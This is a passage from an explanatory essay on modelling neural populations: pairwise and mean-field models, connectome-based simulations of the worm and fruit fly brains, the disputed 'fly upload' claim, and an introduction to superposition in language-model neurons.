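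Special arrangements among three, four or more cells might have caused this. To find out whether pairs were enough, the team built the most random model that still matched each cell's firing rate and the correlation between each pair:

P(σ₁, …, σ_N) = (1/Z) · exp(Σ hᵢσᵢ + ½ Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ)

P is the probability of a particular pattern. σᵢ is +1 if cell i fires and −1 if it is silent, and the second sum covers every i and j with i ≠ j. A higher hᵢ makes cell i more likely to fire, and a positive Jᵢⱼ makes cells i and j more likely to match. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the patterns add up to 1. The pair term has the same form as Hopfield's energy with the sign reversed. Hopfield chose his weights to store memories, whereas Schneidman and colleagues fitted theirs to recordings.

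A simplified case with ten cells shows how weak correlations add up. Every h is 0, so each cell fires half the time, and every J is 0.05. The correlation between any two cells is then only about 0.08, and they fire together 27% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. But when all ten cells fire, all 45 pairs match, and each match raises the probability of that pattern. All ten therefore fire together in 0.86% of windows, almost nine times the 0.10% expected for independent cells.

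For ten real cells, the model has 55 adjustable numbers (ten h's and 45 J's) to describe 1,024 possible patterns. It predicted the rates of common patterns to within 10%. Schneidman and colleagues measured the total correlation in a group by how much less random its activity was than that of independent cells. The pair model captured about 90% of this correlation. They got similar results from guinea pig retinas and from cortical neurons in a dish.

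In one group, two cells had a J of almost zero but a correlation of 0.11, because both had a strong positive J with a third cell. The J's are not synapses, since a J may reflect input that two cells share, or the film itself. So the model describes which patterns occur and how often, but does not identify the mechanism that produces them.

### Larger groups

A model that works for ten cells might not work for 100. In *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014) returned to the salamander with recordings from a patch of retina that contains about 200 ganglion cells, and modelled groups of up to 120. For groups of about 40 cells or more, the model based on pairs of cells made slightly inaccurate predictions of how often the whole group was silent and how often many cells fired at once.

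The team corrected this by adding a term that depends only on how many cells are firing. The addition is small, since a model of 120 cells already has 7,260 parameters for single cells and pairs. It also improved the predictions for particular sets of three cells, even though the new term doesn't distinguish one cell from another. The best description therefore combined details of individual cells with a collective variable.

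*Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a review, describes tests elsewhere in the brain. One used about 100 neurons in the hippocampus of a mouse running along a virtual track. Many of these neurons are place cells, each of which normally fires when the mouse reaches a particular spot. On one run, five place cells failed to fire at their usual spots. A pair model predicted the failures from the other neurons' activity, while a model that used only the mouse's position did not predict them at all. Pair models also worked for 37 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, and a related model had some success with the worm *C. elegans*.

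Models based on pairs of neurons won't always be enough, however. *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons* (Leen and Shea-Brown, 2015) showed that a fluctuating input shared by many simple spiking neurons can produce strong correlations that no pair model captures. Shared input is common in the brain, so researchers have to test whether pair models are enough for each new group of neurons. Strong collective order doesn't seem to require fine-tuning, at least in the retina. *The structured ‘low temperature’ phase of the retinal population code* (Ioffe and Berry, 2017) found that this order persisted when the visual stimulus changed, and suggests that it is typical of groups of 100 or more neurons.

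### Two equations for a whole population

A pair model still contains every neuron. Montbrió, Pazó and Roxin (2015), in *Macroscopic description for networks of spiking neurons*, got rid of the individual neurons altogether, and did so without approximation. They started with a simple spiking neuron:

dV/dt = V² + η + J · r + I(t)

V is the neuron's voltage, in units that make the other constants disappear. η is a constant input that differs from neuron to neuron, r is the firing rate of the whole population, J is now the strength of the connections, and I(t) is an outside input that every neuron receives. Once V is high enough, the V² term drives it to infinity. This counts as a spike, and V restarts from minus infinity.

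For an infinite population of such neurons, Montbrió and colleagues derived two equations:

dr/dt = Δ/π + 2rv

dv/dt = v² + η̄ + J · r + I(t) − π²r²

Here v is the mean voltage, η̄ is the centre of the range of constant inputs, and Δ measures their spread. The second equation looks like the one for a single neuron, except for the last term, which replaces the spike and reset. So the way a neuron spikes still affects the population, but it no longer matters which neuron receives which input.

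With Δ = 1, η̄ = −5, J = 15 and no outside input, the equations have two stable firing rates, about 0.08 and 1.03, or 8 and 103 spikes per second if one unit of time is 10 milliseconds. The Wilson-Cowan equations can also have two stable levels, but like most firing-rate equations they leave out the effects of neurons firing together. Montbrió and colleagues simulated 10,000 neurons and gave them a sudden input. The firing rate overshot and oscillated before it settled, because many neurons fired together for a while, and their two equations reproduced the oscillation. A rhythmic input that made the equations behave chaotically did the same to the simulated neurons.

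### What the exact result needs

The derivation assumes infinitely many neurons, each connected to all the others, and synapses that act instantly. It also assumes that each neuron has a constant input and that these inputs follow a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. It applies only to neurons that can fire at arbitrarily low rates, which excludes cells that start firing at a definite frequency, like the squid fibre in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations.

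The shape of the distribution mattered little. When the inputs were normally distributed or spread evenly over a range, the two equations were no longer exact, but the simulated population behaved in much the same way. Montbrió and colleagues also made the neurons identical and gave each its own random noise. The derivation doesn't apply to this case, but the equations still predicted the firing rate closely. Some variety among the neurons makes the population easier to describe. The equations did worse when the neurons were identical and had no noise, because the population then doesn't settle into the simple distribution of voltages that the derivation relies on.

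The assumption about connections is the hardest to accept for real brains. Montbrió and colleagues let some neurons respond more strongly than others to the rest of the population, which added one term to the first equation, but every neuron still responded to the same average. In the cortex, each neuron connects to particular other neurons, so one average can't represent each one's input.

*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of mean-field models, calls the two equations one of the clearest examples of population dynamics derived exactly from single neurons. But even a correct equation for the average can miss much of what a population does. *Second type of criticality in the brain uncovers rich multiple-neuron dynamics* concludes from recordings in macaque motor cortex that neurons there can fluctuate together in many ways that are not visible in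 their average activity.

### Wiring that single neurons don't reveal

Particular connections can also shape collective activity while leaving the typical behaviour of each neuron unchanged. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2024), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out how this happens in a large network whose activity is chaotic even without input. They built its wiring by adding up many simple components:

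wᵢⱼ = Σ Dₐ ℓₐᵢ rₐⱼ (summing over the components a)

As before, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. Component a, which has strength Dₐ, takes a weighted sum of the network's activity, using the weights rₐⱼ, and feeds the result back to the units in the proportions ℓₐᵢ. If a few components are much stronger than the rest, the wiring has a low effective rank. If all the components are equally strong, the effective rank is their number divided by the number of units, so 1,250 equal components in a network of 5,000 units give an effective rank of 0.25.

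To describe the collective activity, Clark and colleagues used its dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the units vary together. It is calculated from the variances λ along the main directions of activity:

dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Four directions with equal variance give a dimension of 4. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the activity lies along one of them.

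The effective rank had no influence on how much a typical unit fluctuated or how quickly. Those depended only on the overall strength of the connections. But the effective rank, R, did change the dimension. When the connections are only just strong enough for chaos, the rule is

dimension = (dimension with purely random wiring) / (1 + 1/R)

An effective rank of 0.25 therefore reduces the dimension to a fifth. A researcher would find a large difference between this network and a purely random one by recording many units at once, but none by recording them one at a time. Simulations of 5,000 units agreed with the theory. Clark (2022) had already found in *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks* that collective fluctuations in random networks typically last much longer than those of single units.

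Differences between individual units still had an effect. When Clark and colleagues multiplied the outputs of different units by different amounts, the dimension fell, much as it did with a low effective rank. Experimenters often rescale their recordings so that every neuron varies by the same amount, but this didn't undo the effect, because the differences had already shaped the network's activity. The dimension depended on how widely the units differed, not on which unit had which multiplier.

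The team then examined a map of 18,028 neurons in the brain of a fruit fly. They measured how evenly the wiring is spread over its components and got 0.18, compared with 0.5 for random wiring, so real wiring does have this kind of structure. But in the fly, the directions along which a component collects activity overlap with those along which it sends activity back, so effective rank and overall strength are no longer enough to determine the dimension. Clark and colleagues did not simulate the fly's activity, and their networks had not learned anything.

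The theory will also be hard to test on recordings. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) finds that the dimensionality of activity in current recordings reveals little about the wiring because the recordings are too short. Comparing how activity is oriented in different situations may work better.

### Weak emergence is enough

These results are good evidence for weak emergence. Few people would guess from correlations below 0.1 that ten cells would fire together several times a minute. But none of the results requires strong emergence. Prinz, Montbrió, Clark and their colleagues all calculated the behaviour of the whole from units and connections alone.

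Interactions within groups of three or more cells can account for the 10% of correlation that the retinal pair model misses, and these groups are also made of interacting parts. A model of this type that included every possible group would match the observed patterns exactly, whatever had caused them, so this kind of analysis could not reveal strong emergence even if it existed.

Which details modellers need to keep depends on what they want to predict. To predict the speed of the lobster's rhythm, they need to know about the pacemaker's ion channels. To predict the average rate in Montbrió's population, they need the spread of the inputs but not the input to any particular neuron. Wiring maps usually lack both kinds of information, which is a problem for models built from them.

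### How simple can one cortical neuron be?

How much detail a model of a cortical neuron can leave out depends partly on where the input arrives. If current enters at the cell body, a modeller can reasonably treat the cell as a single point with one voltage, as integrate-and-fire models do. Montbrió and colleagues used a simple model of this kind, but it describes how any neuron that can fire at arbitrarily low rates behaves near its threshold.

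But cortical neurons normally receive their input through thousands of synapses, most of them on branches called dendrites. Many of these synapses have NMDA receptors, which let more current through when the voltage around them is raised. Nearby synapses that are active together can therefore amplify each other's effects, and the same signals can have a different effect if they are spread over several branches. A model with one voltage can't reproduce this, because it has no branches. Each branch in effect applies its own nonlinearity before the cell body combines the results, so a cortical neuron can behave more like a small network of artificial units than like a single unit.

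## Can a nervous system's activity be predicted from its wiring?

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. A good one also counts the synapses between each pair of neurons, but it doesn't show how strong each synapse is or how each neuron turns its input into output. The lobster circuits that Prinz and colleagues simulated all had the same basic wiring, but very few of them behaved like a real lobster's. So a connectome can't always determine what a nervous system does. Researchers can best measure how much it determines in practice by studying a worm and a fly, whose wiring they know almost completely.

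### Forty years with a map of the worm

The biologist John White published a nearly complete connectome of *C. elegans* in 1986, pieced together from five worms. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, it was little help to people who wanted to simulate the animal. A model of crawling appeared in 1991. In 2004 a team in Hiroshima had a simulated worm that reacted to a poke on the head, but they didn't know the electrical properties of its neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction. A volunteer project called OpenWorm began in 2011. That year David Dalrymple, who planned to stimulate the neurons of living worms with light, expected to be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. Dalrymple gave up this work in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025.

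By the essay's demanding standard for success, a simulated worm should behave like a real one in the same conditions, react as a real one would to a poke or a flash of light, and not become less accurate over time.

An ordinary laptop can simulate 302 neurons, so the obstacle was a lack of data on how strongly the neurons affect each other. Electron microscopy can't provide this data because it maps wiring only in dead, sliced tissue. Researchers traditionally measure the strength of these effects by attaching a fine glass electrode to a living cell, and a skilled experimenter can do this with about three cells at once.

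### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light instead of electrodes. They engineered worms in which every neuron responds to purple light and also contains a protein that glows when the neuron is active. Every 30 seconds they aimed a brief pulse at one neuron and recorded what the others did. Across 113 worms, each held still for up to 40 minutes, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. This is about a quarter of the 90,902 measurements that Boyden and Körding's plan needs for the whole worm, though it combines data from many animals, which Boyden and Körding wanted to avoid.

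Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Most of the others were too variable to classify either way. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were the most likely to respond to each other, and the chance of a response fell as the number of steps between them grew, so the wiring mattered. But many directly connected neurons reliably failed to respond to each other.

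A signal can also travel through other neurons, so it would be unfair to compare each response only with the number of direct synapses. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome, guessed from gene activity whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and stimulated each simulated neuron in turn. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have a larger measured one. But the predicted sizes were poor, with an R² below zero. R² compares a model's errors with the errors someone would make by guessing the average response every time:

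R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. The simulation predicted the size of a response less accurately than a guess that ignores the wiring.

The predictions might have been poor because of wrong guesses about the synapses. For example, a neuron called AFD has the chemistry to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but in living worms it excites AIY. Randi and colleagues fitted the strength and sign of every connection to their measurements, without adding any connections to the connectome. The predictions improved but were still poor.

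### Signals outside the synapses

Neurons can also communicate without synapses by releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and affect any neuron with a matching receptor. A connectome doesn't show these signals. To see how much they mattered, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. A smaller share of neuron pairs responded than in normal worms, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better.

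*Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes a neuron called RID that has only a few weak outgoing synapses. Stimulating RID produced strong responses in three other types of neuron. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons took two or three steps and relied on single synapses that appear in only one of four connectomes. The responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The three types also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces.

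In this experiment, neuropeptides triggered activity directly and within about a second, a speed similar to that of ordinary transmitters, as The Transmitter reported. Neuroscientists often think of neuropeptides as slowly adjusting how sensitive a neuron is, rather than triggering activity themselves.

Even so, neuropeptides can explain only part of the mismatch. Of the 1,314 reliable pairs in the earlier version, 53 (about 4%) reliably failed to respond in the mutants. This is a minimum for the pairs that use neuropeptides, because it leaves out those that also use synapses. But the wiring also predicted responses poorly in the mutants, which had lost most of their neuropeptide signals.

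The team then recorded neural activity in unstimulated worms and tried to predict which neurons would be active together. Predictions based on the measured responses, which show how signals spread, were more accurate than predictions based on synapse counts. However, the worms in the main experiment were immobile and less active than normal ones, and some connections may work only when a worm is hungry or moving.

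### The wiring makes a comeback

*Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, published by The Transmitter in 2025, describes two later, apparently contradictory studies from the laboratory of Andrew Leifer, who had led the stimulation experiments. In one, Sophie Dvali and colleagues compared the organisation of the wiring with that of the measured signals. The groups of neurons with many synapses among themselves were mostly different from the groups that responded together, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which has its own separate community of neurons. The best-connected neurons in the wiring were also mostly not the best-connected in the signals, though AVEL and AVER, a pair involved in backward movement, were prominent in both. Dvali suggested that some neurons with many synapses may be active only in certain situations.

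The other study rescued the connectome. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, fitted a model to part of the data from the stimulation experiments. The model is a noisy linear dynamical system, which in its basic form is

x(t + 1) = W · x(t) + input + noise

Here x(t) lists every neuron's activity at time t, and W is a table of connection strengths. During fitting, entries for connections in the connectome could take any value, and all other entries stayed at zero.

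Such a model can still predict how one neuron responds to another when no synapse connects them directly. Suppose A excites B with a strength of 0.5 and B excites C with a strength of 0.4. If an experimenter raises A's activity by 1, the model predicts that C's activity will rise by 0.2 two steps later.

Creamer and colleagues tested the model on worms they had not used for fitting. The correlation between its predictions and the measured responses of individual neurons was 92% of the correlation between the responses of different groups of worms. A model could reach that score with a modest correlation. If the responses of two groups of worms had a correlation of only 0.5, for example, the model would need a correlation of 0.46. It is still a strong result, because no model can be expected to predict differences between worms that it has no information about. When the team scrambled the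 connectome but kept the same number of connections, the model did much worse. Allowing connections that the real connectome lacks did not improve it.

The same laboratory had fitted connection strengths in 2023 and got poor predictions, but that fit assumed that the network had settled into a steady state, whereas the new model follows activity as it changes. The new score also allows for how much worms vary. Both studies support the conclusion that the connectome predicts little until researchers use recorded activity to work out what its connections do.

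The model's success doesn't prove that most signals take the routes it assigns to them. In the worm, any neuron can reach any other in at most four steps, so a fitted model could reproduce the effect of a neuropeptide signal through a chain of synapses. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that the source of the causality is hidden inside the model, and suggested testing it on a part of the worm that researchers already understand well. Creamer thinks that signals outside synapses are a minority overall but may be very important for a particular pair of neurons.

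*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* combines wiring with recordings to model the neurons that control the worm's crawling. Without stimulation, the simulated neurons for forward movement settled at higher activity than those for reversing, so the network was biased towards moving forward. An earlier version, *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025), states that anatomy does not predict activity without physiology or dynamics. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* reports that highly connected neurons in the connectome help to predict which parts of the worm's brain are active together, but describes the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

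### One equation for a whole fly brain

The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain, more than 400 times as many as the worm has in its whole body. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) uses the connectome of the fly's central brain to model all 127,400 of its neurons as identical leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each one rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45 millivolts and has a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds. Incoming spikes change a neuron's input, g, and their effect fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it raises g in every neuron it contacts by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if its transmitter is excitatory, or lowers g by the same amount if its transmitter is inhibitory.

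Solving the model's equations for one spike shows that a single synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron is 7 millivolts below its threshold, so it needs spikes from about 160 synapses at once to fire. The only number that Shiu and colleagues were free to choose was 0.275. The others came from earlier experiments and models, and the transmitters were predicted.

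No neuron in this model fires until the team activates one. When the team made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 10 times a second, 45 neurons responded, and at 200 times a second 455 did. They included MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with. To test whether this response depended on the details of the wiring, the team shuffled the connection strengths at random. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons then activated MN9 in one out of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the real wiring.

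Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight of them activate MN9. The team also activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, to see which would lift the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would, and ten of them did. Four of the other 95 types also lifted it, although the model had predicted that they would not.

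Experiments agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could test. This figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because only 14 of the 106 neuron types lifted the proboscis. A model that always predicted "no" would have been right about 87% of them. Shiu's model was right about 95% and found ten of the 14. Without these 106 predictions, its overall score is 84%, which is probably a fairer measure.

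Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that the Ir94e taste neurons attracted flies to weakly salty food. The model correctly predicted that these neurons suppress feeding, but too weakly to stop a fly from eating something very sweet. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same target, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Based on these counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate the target. The model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the target.

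### What the fly model gets wrong

The failures have identifiable causes. Activating one type of neuron, Phantom, makes real flies extend their proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits another neuron that helps to extend the proboscis. In a real fly, activating Phantom may therefore reduce Scapula's inhibition of that neuron. In the model, every neuron starts with a firing rate of zero, so Scapula is already silent and inhibiting it changes nothing.

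Another type of neuron, Usnea, matters a lot for feeding in real flies but hardly at all in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that neuropeptides explained the difference, as in the worm. When they disabled a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as they did when Usnea was silenced.

The model also leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections, hunger and other internal states, and neurons that communicate without spikes. Shiu and colleagues don't expect it to predict exact firing rates. It is best at predicting which neurons will respond to a stimulus and which of them can affect a motor neuron.

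### Adding the task

When a connectome doesn't contain enough information to predict a circuit's activity, knowing the circuit's task can supply some of what is missing. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tried this with the part of the fly's brain that detects motion in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). Whittington and Dorrell cited their model in support of explaining neurons by their task.

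The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that the wiring repeats regularly across the eye and that neurons of the same type have the same properties. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the connectome. The unknowns are how quickly each type responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of one synapse between each pair of connected types.

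The team found these numbers by training the model on short films. A second network used the model's activity to estimate how things in the films were moving. It received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The team used no recordings from flies in training, so they could test the model against 26 published studies of real fly neurons.

Training 50 copies of the model produced 50 different sets of values. The team concentrated on the ten copies that performed the task best. Physiologists already knew, for 32 types of neuron, whether they respond more to light getting brighter or to light getting dimmer. The ten copies' typical prediction was right for all 32. The model also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion and that the neurons feeding into them are insensitive to its direction.

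Lappalainen and colleagues then tested the model with parts of it removed. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still predicted neurons' preferences for brightening or dimming well, but predicted their direction preferences poorly. Preferences for brightening or dimming therefore depend mostly on the wiring, while predicting direction preferences also required training on the task. When they trained the model on the task but gave it only the connections between types of neuron, without those between individual cells, it predicted activity poorly.

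This is good evidence for combining bottom-up and top-down modelling, but the team chose a circuit whose function researchers already agreed on. For much of the brain, researchers don't know which task to train a model on.

### A virtual fly goes viral

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off itself, and ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* reproduces an announcement stating that Shiu's brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, compared with 91% across all of the model's tested predictions.

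Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. The team, which included Philip Shiu, connected Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's vision model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activated sensory neurons in the brain model. The team then read the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turned it into instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn". A real fly has more than 1,000 of these neurons. Eon chose by hand how strongly each neuron it read would affect the simulated body, and described the vision model's activity as "somewhat decorative" because it barely influenced what the virtual fly did.

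Separate controllers, rather than the brain model, moved the legs. These controllers had already been trained to imitate real flies. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published later that month, points out that a real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord for this work, and that Eon simulated none of them. The essay argues that a short script that made the fly clean if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk could replace the brain and produce much the same video.

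Some of Eon's advisers were unhappy. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised the company not to say it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for clear definitions and agreed tests of success.

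One criticism came from an experiment in which Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026, *The digital sphinx*) connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained a separate artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's 140 motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The simulated body walked very much like a real fly, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues concluded that realistic behaviour is no evidence of a realistic brain when a powerful trained network connects the brain to the body.

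*The digital sphinx* didn't replicate what Eon did, because Eon chose its connections between brain and body by hand. Reviewers for eLife also had reservations. Brunton and colleagues had said that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well in place of the worm's brain, but they hadn't tried one. One reviewer pointed out that crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's wiring might have contributed something real. The reviewer also asked how anyone could have discovered that the model was meaningless without knowing it from the start.

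Scrambling the connectome in a model tests whether the model's results depend on the wiring. Shiu and colleagues' fly model stopped responding to sugar when they scrambled its wiring, and Creamer and colleagues' worm model lost most of its accuracy. If Eon's simulated fly still walked, cleaned itself and ate with its wiring scrambled, the connectome could not be the reason for its behaviour. Eon says its demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behaviour.

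### The same wiring with different activity

*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of what a connectome doesn't determine about neural activity. In it, a "teacher" network represents a real nervous system, and a "student" network represents a scientist's model of it. The two networks have the same connections, but their neurons and synapses have different properties because the scientist doesn't know the real ones. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's activity.

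Describing the theory on the seminar site World Wide (2024), Beiran explained that wiring is often not enough to predict a network's activity, even when the network performs a specific task. Two networks can share a connectome and do the same task while their neurons behave differently. But recordings from a few neurons in the network being modelled (the "teacher") can be enough to make the activity of a model with the same connectome (the "student") agree with the teacher's. The theory can also suggest which neurons to record.

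A made-up network of two neurons shows how this is possible. A and B excite each other, and the connectome tells us that both connections have a strength of 1. It doesn't tell us how strongly each neuron responds to its input. Call these unknown factors a and b:

A(t + 1) = a · B(t)

B(t + 1) = b · A(t)

If neuron A starts at 1 and neuron B at 0, the signal goes to B and returns to A two steps later with a size of ab. The same wiring can therefore produce different activity, depending on the connection strengths a and b. When both are 0.5, the signal returns at a quarter of its original size and soon dies out. When both are 1, it circulates forever, so the network can keep a record that something happened.

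Now suppose we record A and see the signal return at full size. We then know that ab = 1, so the memory will last. We still can't tell whether a and b are both 1 or a is 2 and b is 0.5, but this affects only the size of B's activity, not its timing. By recording only A, we have learned most of what we wanted to know about B. Without the connectome we would have learned much less, because A might have been exciting itself.

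This helps explain why the worm's connectome became much more useful once Creamer and colleagues combined it with recordings. It is also a reason for caution about the model of the fly's visual system, which was trained on a task rather than on recordings. The 50 trained copies settled on different values, and Lappalainen and colleagues had to look at several of them together. They argue that their method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to few others, as is usual in brains.

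Recordings are harder to get in larger animals. According to the Asterisk essay, current microscopes can record activity only to a depth of about three-quarters of a millimetre, which limits whole-brain recordings to worms, flies and young zebrafish. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes a dataset that combines the wiring and activity of nearly 12,000 neurons in part of the mouse's visual cortex.

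### Crude neurons and exact wiring

Bottom-up modellers can point out that every one of these successes depended on the connections between particular neurons. Scrambling these connections ruined the predictions for the worm and the fly's feeding circuit. In the fly's visual system, knowing only how types of neuron connect was not enough, and a mean-field model like Wilson and Cowan's would discard even more detail.

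People who think that most details of neurons don't matter can cite the same models. Shiu and colleagues used the same equation and the same values for every neuron in the fly's central brain, and Creamer's model of the worm contains only weighted sums. Neither includes anything like the 13 kinds of ion channel in Markram's model of rat cortex. These results support a position between the two camps, in which a modeller keeps the wiring and simplifies the neurons. They don't support replacing neurons with collective variables, because both models still represent neurons individually.

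Nobody has given the worm and fly models the same test, so their results don't show that the fly is easier to predict. Randi and colleagues used their model to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons throughout the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues mostly used theirs to answer yes-or-no questions about two well-studied fly circuits, and warned that its firing rates were unlikely to be accurate.

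Size could still make a real difference. A reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued in the comments that each neuron in a 302-neuron worm has its own job, whereas neurons in larger brains are more interchangeable, so a model of a larger brain can tolerate small errors in more of them. Another reader replied that this is true only if the errors are independent and cancel out. Leaving out a whole signalling system would affect many neurons in the same direction, as a tiny dose of LSD does in a human brain. Both the worm and the fly models leave out one such system, the neuropeptides.

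## Is the single neuron a meaningful part of an artificial network?

All of an artificial network's units and weights are in a computer file, and there are no neuropeptides to account for. A researcher can record every unit at once, silence any of them and repeat the experiment exactly. The measurements are complete, so the remaining dispute is about whether neurons are the right parts to describe.

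The dispute is mostly about language models, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which contains thousands of artificial neurons. Both blocks read from a running list of numbers called the residual stream and add their results to it. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, by its current activity and adds the result to the stream.

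The nonlinearity in an MLP block gives a mathematical reason to expect its neurons to matter. It acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons, which makes each one carry a mixture of what several carried before, would usually change the output. The two networks compared earlier gave identical outputs despite such a rotation because they were linear. But the nonlinearity doesn't guarantee that a person could understand what each neuron does, and for several years most researchers thought that nobody could.

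### Cat faces and car fronts

Inception v1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, has a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Language models seem to have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and neurons with a single meaning monosemantic.

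Two studies in 2023 suggested that polysemantic neurons were normal. Bricken and colleagues had a person score neurons in their small model for interpretability, out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project at OpenAI used one language model to write and test explanations of neurons in another, and found about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

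If that were right, a list of what each neuron responds to would be nearly useless. Someone who saw the cat-and-car neuron fire wouldn't know whether the network had detected a cat or a car.

### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is Korean".

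A toy network with two neurons can represent three features this way. Let each feature have a direction, written as the activity it produces in the two neurons:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. When several features are active, the network adds their directions. To read a feature back, a later unit multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results, and sets the total to zero if it is negative.

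Suppose only feature 2 is active, so the neurons are at −0.5 and 0.87. The total for feature 2 is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The totals for features 1 and 3 are both −0.5, which become zero. The network therefore recovers all three values correctly, even though neither neuron can be understood alone. The first neuron, for example, is positive for feature 1 and negative for both of the others.

Features interfere with each other when they are active together. Features 1 and 2, for example, add up to (0.5, 0.87), so each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, their directions cancel completely and the network detects none of them.

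Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often it happens. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. Adding up the squared errors over all the cases gives

average error with three features in two neurons = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and ignore feature 3. The best the network can then do for feature 3 is to guess its average value every time:

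average error with one neuron per feature = p(1 − p)

If each feature is active 1% of the time, the error is 0.00015 with superposition and 0.0099 without it, so superposition is about 65 times better. It is worse if each feature is active half the time, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.25. The errors are equal when each feature is active exactly one third of the time. Superposition works well for rare features because they are seldom active together, and most things that text can be about are rare.

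Larger networks have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, so any two interfere less with each other. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a plain-language account, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a very simple network to remember 400 features with only 30 neurons.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

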